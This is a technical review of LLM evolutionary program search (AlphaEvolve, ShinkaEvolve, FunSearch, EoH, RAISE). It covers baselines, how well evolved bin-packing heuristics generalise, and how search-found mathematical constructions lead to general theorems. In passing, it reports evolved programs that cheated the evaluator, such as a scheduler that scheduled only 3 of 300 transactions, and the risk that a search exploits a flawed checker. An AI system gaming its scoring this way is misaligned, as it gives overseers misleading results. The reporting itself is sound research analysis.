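| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
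| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of the close results could be due to chance. A poor set-up is a less likely explanation, because Robert Lange, ShinkaEvolve's first author, helped with its runs.

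A $20 budget was not enough to match AlphaEvolve on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, while no other method in the table got past 438. Gideoni and colleagues observe that on this problem language models often, at least at first, write a construction from scratch instead of extending a known one.

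On the other problems, part of the explanation may be that a candidate program could run for up to five minutes and do its own numerical optimisation. Much of the search could therefore happen inside a single program, whichever method produced it.

The baselines also did well on other kinds of task. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten AtCoder problems, with 50 programs per problem, but these were public scores, which have the weakness that private re-scoring exposed. In ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. The model's first drafts of code almost never ran in these competitions, so both baselines needed an extra step in which the model read the error messages and corrected its code.

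Independent sampling has a statistical advantage as well, because the tighter bound for programs fixed in advance applies to its candidates.

### What people contribute before the search starts

Part of the gain can come from the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing states the best known result, suggests putting larger circles near the centre and names a suitable optimisation package. In tests by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because they were written to prevent ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. When two systems use different prompts, part of the difference in their scores may therefore be due to the hints.

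The formulation of the problem had a larger effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mix of waves, and a smaller bound is better. Mathematicians build the function from a family of polynomials, and the search sets how much of each to use. With four polynomials, a 2017 paper had reached 0.3523, and every method in the table stopped at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all found 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation improved the bound more than ten times as much as searching within the old one had.

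They also restricted the allowed answers on three other problems, and the methods again scored almost the same. For example, when no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods packed 26 circles with radii totalling 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without that limit.

These results suggest that an expert sets the limit and any reasonable search will then reach it, but a later experiment suggests that the expert's formulation matters less when it leaves choices to the model. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran four frameworks on the uncertainty inequality with two models, keeping the prompts and the evaluator the same. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best result was 0.3521, the familiar limit. With Gemini 3 Flash it was 0.3288, at less than a third of the cost per run and well below what Gideoni and colleagues had reached with eight polynomials. The problem's formulation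 hadn't changed, so the newer model presumably made better use of choices that the evaluator already allowed.

### Agent scaffolds that won by luck

Noise was the main problem when Gideoni and colleagues searched for agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question, for instance to write a draft and then check it. They wanted scaffolds that would help GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, with AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They ran each scaffold three times on the 30 questions from 2024, then tested the highest-scoring one on the 2025 questions.

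The scaffolds selected by ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS (an earlier system for designing agents) all lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the 2024 and 2025 questions. On the 2025 questions, they also did worse than majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer from five or ten attempts at the same question.

If the 2025 questions were harder, that probably explains at most half of the drop, because majority vote, which no search had selected for its 2024 score, lost only about 5 points. When the researchers ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, accuracy was also lower than the search had recorded. This is the selection bias expected from picking the best of 50 or more noisy scores. After the extra runs, there was no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling.

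Testing every scaffold more thoroughly would be expensive, so Gideoni and colleagues used an evaluation cascade, in which only the scaffolds that do best in a small first test go on to a larger one. Their second stage runs each scaffold many more times, whereas AlphaEvolve's uses harder cases. They estimate that if the top 20% of scaffolds reach the second stage, the cascade costs half as much as giving every scaffold the larger test. They then chose the scaffold with the highest probability of dominance, which is the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each of its rivals.

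With this cascade, independent sampling selected a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners on the 2025 questions. Independent sampling never uses scores to write new candidates, so the improvement must have come from better selection. But the new winner was only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. The cascade also can't remove luck in the choice of questions, because it tests candidates repeatedly on the same 30.

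### Larger budgets and newer models

A run of 100 rounds or $20 is short for a method that used about a million samples in FunSearch, and evolution may help more in longer runs. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite work by Tsoukalas and colleagues on formal proofs, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

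The number of runs can matter as much as their length. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran the frameworks OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. On Cloudcast, where the task is to send data between cloud regions cheaply, EvoX had the worst expected score from a single run but the best from 40. Comparing frameworks on one run each, as in the nine-problem test, can therefore misidentify the best one.

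The same group then compared evolution with independent sampling using equal numbers of tokens in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). Oved, Pony and colleagues found that one step of evolution used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, mainly because its prompt includes earlier programs. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times the computation.

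When evolution and the baseline used the same number of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of 15 combinations of task and framework and fell slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on Heilbronn's triangle problem, it led by 23% to 28%. These figures exclude programs that cheated. Before those programs were removed, the largest lead was fivefold, from a scheduling program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions.

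Oved and colleagues think that repeated editing helps on Heilbronn's problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. Their comparison probably understates evolution's advantage in long runs, because by the end independent sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still making progress.

Framework developers have evidence that the search procedure matters. *CodeEvolve* compares its full system with a version that only repeats the original prompt and starting program, using a fairly small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The full system did better on every problem from the AlphaEvolve set, and it was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve's result on packing 32 circles. But the comparison is based on the number of programs evaluated, so it doesn't account for the extra compute each evolutionary step uses.

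Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled test. Their system requests several different programs from the model in one reply, and they compared this with separate requests from the same context. On the uncertainty inequality, the average result was 0.331 for joint requests and 0.347 for separate ones, a difference about four times the larger of the two standard deviations. Each version evaluated about 800 programs per run, so extra sampling can't explain the difference. The test covered one task with one model, and both versions used evolution, so it is stronger evidence for better ways of requesting candidates than for evolution itself.

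Researchers still disagree about how complex a search needs to be. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes a simpler alternative to both evolution and repeated sampling, whereas *LEVI* (2026) argues that a stronger search architecture can substitute for a larger language model.

Newer models could change the answer, since none of these comparisons used the strongest models of late 2026. A better model might write an excellent program at the first attempt, leaving less for evolution to improve, or it might make better use of information from the search. Yang and colleagues got mixed results when they moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash. The best circle packings from the four frameworks became nearly equal, with the range of totals narrowing from 2.377 to 2.636 down to 2.631 to 2.636. On the uncertainty inequality, the range widened from between 0.352 and 0.359 to between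 0.329 and 0.365.

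## Do evolved heuristics work on instances they were not scored on?

Evolved heuristics (quick rules that don't guarantee the best answer) usually keep their advantage on new instances from the distribution they were scored on, but often lose it on other distributions. The most detailed evidence comes from online bin packing, where the two standard heuristics are Best Fit and First Fit.

Best Fit and First Fit are both priority functions, which take the size of the new item and the free space in each bin and return a score for every bin. The item goes into the highest-scoring bin that can hold it, and an empty bin is always available. Best Fit gives higher scores to bins with less free space. First Fit gives every bin the same score and breaks ties in favour of the oldest, so each item goes into the earliest-opened bin with room. A new heuristic therefore needs only a few lines of code, which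 makes the problem convenient for evolutionary search.

### What FunSearch evolved

Romera-Paredes and colleagues started FunSearch from Best Fit and evolved priority functions for two kinds of list. One search produced a uniform rule from 20 lists of 120 items, with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100 and bins that hold 150. The other produced a Weibull rule from five lists of 5,000 items, with bins that hold 100. Those item sizes averaged about 40 and followed a Weibull distribution, which the team chose because it resembles many real scheduling problems.

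They then tested the uniform rule on four public sets, OR1 to OR4. The lists in OR1 are as long as the training lists, and each later set has longer ones. The table gives the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound on the minimum possible.

| Test lists | First Fit | Best Fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR2 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| OR3 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
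| OR4 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

The uniform rule's lead over Best Fit grew from half a point on OR1 to about 2.5 points on OR4. The rules therefore worked on new draws and new list sizes, the first two levels of transfer. But all the test lists had the same distribution of item sizes as the training lists, and none was shorter.

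Changing the bin capacity reversed one of these results. In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested the Weibull rule on lists of 1,000 items. It beat Best Fit when the bin capacity was 100 (3.78% against 4.87%, where lower is better) but lost when the capacity was 500 (6.75% against 4.50%). On lists of 10,000 items, it beat Best Fit at both capacities.

### A test on 6,064 instances

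*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved heuristics with five hand-made ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Three of the evolved heuristics came from FunSearch: the Weibull rule, the uniform rule and a second rule for uniform lists. Another came from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which evolves a plain-language description of each heuristic along with its code, and the last came from a version of EoH that evolves only code. Both EoH systems trained on Weibull lists.

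Best Fit ranked first overall, with the lowest average excess of bins over the lower bound on all but two datasets. The uniform rule came second, although it never won a dataset outright. The Weibull rule did worst on every dataset, including one where item sizes followed a Weibull distribution with different parameters from those in training. Its average excess was 113%, compared with 5.85% for Best Fit.

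Specialist rules beat Best Fit on some datasets. The second FunSearch rule performed best on a dataset with bin capacities between 100 and 150, close to the capacity of 150 it was trained on, but it did poorly overall. EoH's code-only rule performed best on the Weibull dataset.

Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the evolved rules by retuning their constants with a standard tool. Across the whole suite, the effects ranged from a loss of 2.5% to a gain of 0.9%, and Sim and colleagues suggest that the rules are too specialised for tuning to help. That conclusion goes too far, because they tuned each rule on five lists from its original distribution, which doesn't show whether tuning for the new distribution would help. Five lists were also too few to tune the uniform rule safely. Tuning raised its excess on OR4 from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than Best Fit.

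An average over datasets depends on which datasets it includes. Sim and colleagues therefore added an instance space analysis, which maps individual instances by their measurable features and marks where each heuristic does well. For each heuristic, they evolved lists of items that it packed into fewer bins than any of its nine rivals did. They drew the item sizes from between 20 and 100 and searched for a suitable order of arrival. The search found 100 such lists for each heuristic except Next Fit, a simple rule that keeps only one bin open, for which it found none. They then described each list by ten statistical features and projected these onto a flat map.

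On the map, the lists that evolved rules won were mostly separate from those that hand-made rules won. Rules trained on Weibull lists won in different regions from rules trained on uniform lists. The uniform rule's wins overlapped with Best Fit's, which is consistent with their similar rankings.

The same lists also test generality within one range of sizes. Sim and colleagues ran each heuristic on the 800 lists that it had not won and counted how often it came within 1% of the winner. The second FunSearch rule did so on 28% of them, the uniform rule on 20% and Best Fit on 12%. On the 12 public datasets, the figures were 40% for Best Fit, 30% for the uniform rule and 27% for the second FunSearch rule. The two FunSearch rules therefore handled unusual orders of arrival better than Best Fit when sizes stayed between 20 and 100, but lost that advantage when the sizes changed.

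### What the evolved code does

The test scores don't show why the rules fail elsewhere, but Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the evolved code does. The uniform rule is a list of 11 conditions on the space an item would leave in a bin. If some bin would have 7 units or fewer left, the rule uses one of the bins with the tightest fit. Otherwise it takes the first bin that would have more than 21 left. It never chooses a bin that would have between 8 and 21 left, because an empty bin always gets a higher score. About half of the code therefore has no effect.

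The rule either fills a bin almost completely or leaves enough room for at least one more item. This makes sense when no item is smaller than 20, because any gap smaller than 20 is wasted.

The Weibull rule was much harder to understand. It gives each bin a score from a formula in the item size and the free space, then subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin. Herrmann and Pallez couldn't predict its behaviour from the code. They compared its decisions, item by item, with those of Worst Fit, which always picks the emptiest open bin. The Weibull rule often opened a new bin where Worst Fit would have left a gap of less than about 20 units, although the number 20 appears nowhere in its code. Apart from that and a preference for perfect fits, it behaved much like Worst Fit.

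Both rules therefore avoid awkward gaps, and Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, use the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use the first open bin that would have at least b units left.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

Suppose bins hold 150 units, the thresholds are a = 5 and b = 24, and an item of 60 arrives when one bin has 75 units free and another has 90. Best Fit puts it in the first bin and leaves 15 units, too little for any item. The two-threshold rule rejects that bin because 15 lies between 5 and 24, and uses the second bin, leaving 30 units.

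Both choices leave 105 units free in total, but Best Fit leaves 15 free in one bin and 90 in another, while the two-threshold rule leaves 75 and 30. If the next two items are 72 and 28, Best Fit puts the 72 in the bin with 90 free, leaving 18, and has to open a new bin for the 28. The two-threshold rule fits the 72 into the bin with 75 free and the 28 into the bin with 30, so it needs no new bin.

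The two-threshold rule relies on suitable items arriving later. If the next item had been 90, it would have fitted exactly into one of Best Fit's bins, while the two-threshold rule would have needed a new one. Relying on later items helps on average over a long list, but a short list may run out while many bins are still half empty. Herrmann and Pallez found that the uniform rule, which relies on later items in the same way, did worse than Best Fit on lists of fewer than 90 items.

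The two-threshold rule loses its advantage when items are small. If every item is smaller than b, the rule stops filling each bin when b units are left. With bins of capacity c, it can then use up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary, which is about 19% too many when c = 150 and b = 24.

The thresholds may also explain some of the rankings on the public datasets, where capacities run from 50 to 1.5 million. The uniform rule's thresholds are fixed at 7 and 21 units. An item will rarely leave so little space in a bin that holds 100,000, so the rule gives almost every bin the same score and acts like First Fit, an old heuristic. This may partly explain why the rule came second.

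The Weibull rule also depends on units. If every size and capacity doubles, one term in its formula doubles while another stays the same, so changing the units alone can change the rule's decisions. Some of its poor results may come from this rather than from the new mix of sizes. Rescaling every list to the training capacity would separate the two causes.

### Did the narrow code lead to a general idea?

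The two-threshold rule was slightly better than the evolved rules even on the distributions they were evolved on. With a = 5 and b = 24, it used 0.71% fewer bins than the uniform rule and 2.71% fewer than Best Fit on average. On Weibull lists, a version that uses Worst Fit in the second step, with a = 1 and b = 21, beat the Weibull rule by 0.12% and Best Fit by 3.39%. Many other pairs of thresholds did almost as well. Herrmann and Pallez ran all their experiments, including those used to choose the thresholds, in a few minutes on a laptop, whereas a FunSearch run costs an estimated $800 to $1,400.

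They also tried other uniform and Weibull distributions, and the best version of the new rule beat every standard and evolved heuristic in the comparison. But they chose its thresholds afresh for each distribution, while the evolved rules kept their original constants. They acknowledge that with fixed thresholds, the new rule is as specialised as the evolved ones. The method for making a good rule from a sample of the lists it will face is what worked across these distributions. They tried no other families of distribution, and they expect the method to help only when lists are long and small items are rare.

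The evolved code was thus a narrow adaptation that people turned into a more general method. The code transferred to new sizes but no further, while the idea behind it can be stated in a sentence and refitted to new distributions. This seems like a good reason to read evolved programs instead of just running them.

Herrmann and Pallez doubt that the code deserves much credit. They learned how the Weibull rule works from experiments they could have run equally well without seeing the code. They also found no earlier research on lists with these distributions of sizes, which they think is most likely because nobody considered the problem important. A person who had looked at it might have found the two-threshold rule quickly. They concede that it helped to know in advance that something could beat Best Fit.

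Their doubt is more convincing for the Weibull rule than for the uniform one, whose two limits are visible in its code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described half of the idea in 2023, noting that several evolved heuristics used the fullest bin only if the fit was very tight, which avoided small gaps. The two-threshold rule is close to the uniform rule with adjustable limits. Measuring how much the evolved code contributed would require testing experts on the same lists without showing them the code. Herrmann and Pallez had already read it, so they can't provide that comparison.

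### Training on more varied lists

The obvious remedy for a search that scores its candidates on one kind of list is to score them on several. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough before-and-after comparison. It takes the best published packing rules from FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo, in which the language model reflects on why some candidates beat others, and then reruns the same three methods on 128 Weibull lists of 200 to 2,000 items each. The table shows the percentage of excess bins on short lists with a bin capacity of 100 and on long lists with a bin capacity of 200.

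| Method | 200–500 items, published rule | 200–500 items, varied training | 10,000 items, published rule | 10,000 items, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 25.10 | 6.23 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| EoH | 12.16 | 6.19 | 0.41 | 1.70 |
| ReEvo | 8.77 | 6.04 | 0.68 | 1.55 |

Best Fit scores 6.27% on the short lists and 1.54% on the long ones. Varied training removed both the heavy losses on short lists and the gains on long ones. The new rules were about as good as Best Fit everywhere, so there is little reason to run a search. The comparison is imperfect because the new searches used a different language model and, in FunSearch's case, far fewer samples. The published rules are also each method's best, while the new figures are averages of three runs. Even so, all three methods show the same trade-off.

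EoH-S is designed to avoid the trade-off by evolving a team of ten heuristics instead of one. It scores a team by taking the best member's result on each training list and averaging over the lists. A heuristic with a poor average can stay on the team if it is the best on some lists, whereas an ordinary search would discard it. The team's excess was 5.15% on the short lists and 0.14% on the long ones, far better than any single heuristic in the table.

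These figures assume that the user always picks the right heuristic from the team. In online packing, a user can't pack a list ten times and keep the best result, because each placement is final. The method makes more sense for planning a round trip through a set of cities, where a user can compute ten routes and drive the shortest. A team trained on clustered maps of up to 200 cities was tested on evenly spread maps of 500 cities, where its best routes were 11.1% longer than those of a strong solver. For the top ten heuristics from the best rival method, the gap was 15.7%. *EPOCH* (2026) develops the idea of complementary heuristics further, training on routes through 50 cities and testing on routes through 20 to 200.

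### Searching for the lists where a rule fails

A user may not know which other distributions to train on. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) searches for them automatically. It starts with five Weibull lists of 5,000 items. Every five generations, a second search, which doesn't use a language model, looks for a list on which the current best rule does badly and adds it to the scoring set. The new list must stay within a fixed distance of a training list, to avoid scoring rules on cases that would never occur.

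The evolved heuristics were tested on five distributions that were not in the original training set. The table shows the percentage of excess bins for 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 200. EoH and ReEvo trained only on the five Weibull lists.

| Item sizes | Best Fit | EoH | ReEvo | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.72 | 5.18 | 5.47 | 1.95 |
| Normal | 2.80 | 6.31 | 6.54 | 2.91 |
| Lognormal | 1.91 | 1.32 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
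| Exponential | 0.30 | 5.30 | 3.01 | 0.31 |
| Triangular | 3.01 | 5.77 | 3.22 | 1.92 |
| Average | 1.95 | 4.78 | 3.79 | 1.67 |

Over all 60 combinations of distribution, list length and capacity, RAISE averaged 1.95%. Removing its search for hard lists raised the average to 3.60%. But Best Fit, the rule that other searches start from, averaged about 2.10%, so the search for hard lists mostly brought RAISE back to that rule's level.

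Even the small lead over Best Fit is uncertain. Liu and colleagues tried four limits on how far a hard list could be from the training lists. In the table's setting, two of the four resulting versions did worse than Best Fit and one was only just better. The RAISE column shows the version with the best average on these same test distributions, so it includes some selection bias.

Some kinds of variety in the training instances don't help much. *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization* (2025) describes a system that trains packing rules on lists of two lengths, 1,000 and 5,000 items. When Liu and colleagues tested its published rule under the conditions used in the table, the average excess was 3.86%, about the same as ReEvo's.

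It is harder to judge how much peak performance is lost, because the RAISE paper gives no packing scores on new Weibull lists. One hint is that ReEvo got its best lognormal result from narrow training, well ahead of RAISE, so a specialist can also do well on a distribution it never saw. However, the lognormal scores with and without the search for hard lists were almost equal, at 1.45% and 1.40%.

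### Scheduling and routing

Narrow training did much less harm on two other problems that Liu and colleagues tested. In one, a workshop must schedule jobs with different processing times so that the last job finishes as early as possible. EoH trained on five cases with evenly spread processing times. In tests on ten machines across five distributions of processing times, its schedules took on average 1.228 times a theoretical minimum, compared with 1.356 for the best hand-made rule. Broader training with RAISE lowered this only to 1.227.

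In the other problem, vehicles collect goods from customers who appear one at a time. With ten vehicles, the number used in training, EoH and RAISE again performed almost equally well on average across five demand distributions, and both beat the hand-made rules. With five vehicles, EoH did slightly worse than two of the hand-made rules, while RAISE still beat all the hand-made rules.

On the kind of case used in training, RAISE did no worse than EoH in scheduling, scoring 1.238 to EoH's 1.246 (lower is better), but it scored about 0.5% worse in routing. Each figure comes from only five test cases, so differences this small may be luck.

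The contrast with packing is partly due to the strength of the hand-made rules. Best Fit is usually within a few per cent of the lower bound, so a specialised packing rule can fall behind it after a small loss in performance. The evolved scheduling rule started more than 9% ahead of the hand-made rules, so it could still be ahead after losing some of that lead on unfamiliar cases.

Broader training adds little to the cost of the search itself. Liu and colleagues estimate that a packing run with 1,000 calls to a small language model costs about $1.80 with EoH, EoH-S or RAISE. But the number of times a candidate has to pack a list rises from about 5,000 for EoH to 18,000 for RAISE and 128,000 for EoH-S. Those runs need only ordinary processors, but if one evaluation took hours, the same increase could make broader training too expensive.

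## When does a record in mathematics lead to a general result?

A mathematical record can be valuable even if it holds for a single case, whereas a packing rule is useful only if it works on lists that nobody has scored. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, provided that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine places where they cross. For a grid with 11 rows and 21 columns, OpenEvolve found an arrangement with 116 ones. Mathematicians had already proved that such a grid can't hold more, so 116 is the maximum for that size.

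Anyone can confirm the result by counting the ones and checking all 219,450 choices of three rows and three columns. The score doesn't depend on luck, so it will hold up if rechecked, but it provides little information about other grids. Two of the seven programs that Bhan and colleagues print do little more than output a fixed grid. Three others remove some ones at random and then greedily put ones back. That method might work for other sizes, but Bhan and colleagues leave the question to future work.

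The discovery of a finite object leads to a general result only if something connects that object to other cases, such as a rule for building large objects from small ones or a theorem that takes a finite object as input.

### Building large objects from small ones

FunSearch looked for cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line. Pairing every point of a cap set in m dimensions with every point of one in n dimensions gives a cap set in m + n dimensions. We can therefore build an endless series of larger cap sets from a single one by repeatedly pairing it with itself.

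Romera-Paredes and colleagues found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Repeatedly combining this set with copies of itself gives cap sets in higher dimensions, and the number of points grows by a factor of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, per dimension. However, mathematicians already knew a cap set of 112 points in six dimensions, which gives a larger factor of about 2.196. The new record therefore extended to higher dimensions but didn't improve on the cap sets mathematicians could already build there.

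To improve the growth rate, the researchers searched for admissible sets instead. These are collections of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that describe how to combine several small cap sets into a much larger one. A known theorem converts their size into a growth rate. After the researchers noticed the symmetry in one evolved program, they restricted the search to symmetric sets, which raised the best proven rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

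AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result also extends to larger cases. The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The 4×4 case was one of 54 combinations of matrix sizes that AlphaEvolve tried. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known result on 38 of them and improved on it in 14.

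The scheme works on larger matrices because it never swaps the order of two factors, so the entries it multiplies can themselves be matrices, for which a × b and b × a generally differ. To multiply two 16×16 matrices, we cut each into sixteen 4×4 blocks, apply the scheme to the blocks, and use it again to compute each of the 48 block products. This takes 48², or 2,304, multiplications, compared with 2,401 for Strassen's method. For n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.7925, compared with n^2.8074 for Strassen's method.

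Later work extended the scheme to more number systems. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) describes a version without complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* that this version works in any number system that allows division by 2.

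The scheme uses fewer multiplications but can still take more work overall, because it also needs additions. The first version without complex numbers used 315 additions and similar operations at each step, and Dumas and colleagues cut this to 204. Based on the leading terms of the cost formulas, the 315-operation version beats the common Strassen–Winograd method only for matrices with at least about 10¹⁷ rows, far too many for any computer to store. With 204 operations, the threshold is about a million rows, and it falls to about 4,500 if both methods first convert the matrices to a more convenient form.

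### Programs that work for every size

Some researchers search for a general construction from the start. Georgiev and colleagues did this with their generalizer mode, which averages a program's results over many problem sizes. One of their problems is to find the smallest possible Kakeya set, which is a set that contains a line in every direction. Each point has three coordinates, which are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime number p, and the arithmetic wraps around at p.

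AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The main part of the construction contains a point (x, y, z) if y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z are both squares modulo p, where g = (p − 1)/4.

This works because, along any line in a direction (1, a, b), each of the two expressions is a quadratic in x with leading term x². We can choose where the line starts so that both quadratics are perfect squares, which puts every point of the line in the set. The program adds some extra points with x = 0 to cover the remaining directions, in which x doesn't change.

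x and the two squares determine each point in the main part. There are p choices for x and (p + 1)/2 for each square, so the main part has p(p + 1)²/4 points, or about a quarter of the whole space when p is large.

AlphaEvolve supplied only the program. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then proved that the full set has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, that is 53 points out of 125. AlphaProof, a Google system that writes formal proofs, translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The result now covers infinitely many primes that the evaluator never tested.

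The improvement was small, because the best earlier construction had the same first two terms and the new one only sharpened the remainder. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof was too hard for AlphaProof to formalise, and the mathematicians checked it by hand. They found that the construction was close to one in an existing paper, which nobody had shown AlphaEvolve.

A program can also lead to a general result when people replace it with their own construction. For the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and found a construction that was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one known before. Terence Tao, one of the team, wrote a separate paper about this result.

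Averaging scores over many sizes doesn't remove every narrow adaptation. When AlphaEvolve reproduced a published Nikodym construction, it also added small tricks that happened to help for small primes. Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalised better when they had access to earlier solutions only for small sizes. With fewer solutions to copy, a program may have to rely on a simpler pattern, though the evaluator still needs to score it on a wide range of sizes. Training on a family of related problems also improved generalisation.

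### Finite gadgets in general theorems

A finite object can also lead to a general result by completing the proof of a theorem. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve this way to study how well efficient algorithms can approximate hard problems. One of these problems, MAX-4-CUT, is to give each point of a network one of four colours so that as many links as possible join points of different colours. They studied how close to the best colouring an efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to get.

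The proof turns a problem that is already known to be hard into a colouring problem:

1. It starts with a large system of equations, each with three variables. Telling a system in which nearly all the equations can hold from one in which only about a quarter can is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP.
2. It replaces each equation with a copy of a small network, called a gadget. A colouring can separate more of the gadget's links if the equation holds.
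3. An algorithm that always came close enough to the best colouring would therefore reveal which kind of system it had received.

The same gadget works for any number of equations, so the theorem covers networks of every size. The theorem's strength depends on how many more links the gadget lets us separate when an equation holds than when it fails. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 variables, which proves that it is NP-hard to guarantee 98.7% of the best possible result, compared with the previous limit of 98.83%. For the travelling salesman problem, another gadget was used to prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee a round trip within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest. The earlier factor was 117/116.

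The theorem that uses a gadget limits what a search for better gadgets can achieve. For MAX-3-CUT, AlphaEvolve's gadget gave a limit of 96.49%, better than any earlier gadget of its kind, but a proof with a different structure had already given a stronger limit of about 94.1%. Some of the results for random networks also depend on an unproved conjecture, no matter how good the network AlphaEvolve found is.

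Checking a gadget for MAX-4-CUT is slow because the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Nagda and colleagues therefore also used AlphaEvolve to make the checking program about 10,000 times faster. An evolved checker could contain a mistake that the search would exploit, so they verified the final gadgets with a slow program that checks every condition.

The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and the best known upper limit on ω comes from a similar kind of theorem. That theorem, proved in earlier work, shows that every valid solution to a certain optimisation problem proves an upper limit on ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

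AlphaEvolve produced about 40% of that improvement by revising an optimisation program that the researchers had written. The other 60% or so came from the researchers' original program and their reformulation of the problem, which let them work with about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. As with the reformulated uncertainty inequality, much of the progress came from people changing the problem that the search had to solve. To make sure that numerical errors couldn't produce a false theorem, Dupont and colleagues used bounds that could only weaken the final result wherever they couldn't calculate a quantity exactly.

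### Reusing the search procedure

Even if a record arrangement can't be extended, the procedure that found it may work on other cases. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) evolve three functions instead of one complete program. One function creates a starting arrangement, another improves it, and the third disturbs it at random. A fixed loop alternates between disturbing and improving, and keeps the best arrangement so far. The improving function can start from any arrangement, including a record that a person has found.

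Kravatskiy and colleagues evolved these functions for packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, then ran the same program on 12 to 24 hexagons with a larger budget. It set new records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons but did worse than existing packings for 14, 17 and 23. After an expert made small changes to the code, it set records for those three sizes too. By contrast, the best program from ordinary evolution on 11 hexagons produced overlapping hexagons when they tried it on larger numbers.

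They also studied spherical codes, where the aim is to place a given number of points on a sphere so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible. They evolved one version on a single case, 600 points in 11 dimensions, and a general version on many cases in 8 to 16 dimensions. They tested both on 90 arrangements from a catalogue of records in the same range of dimensions, starting from each record. The general version improved 53 of the records. Its average improvement was 0.18%, compared with 0.08% for the version evolved on one case.

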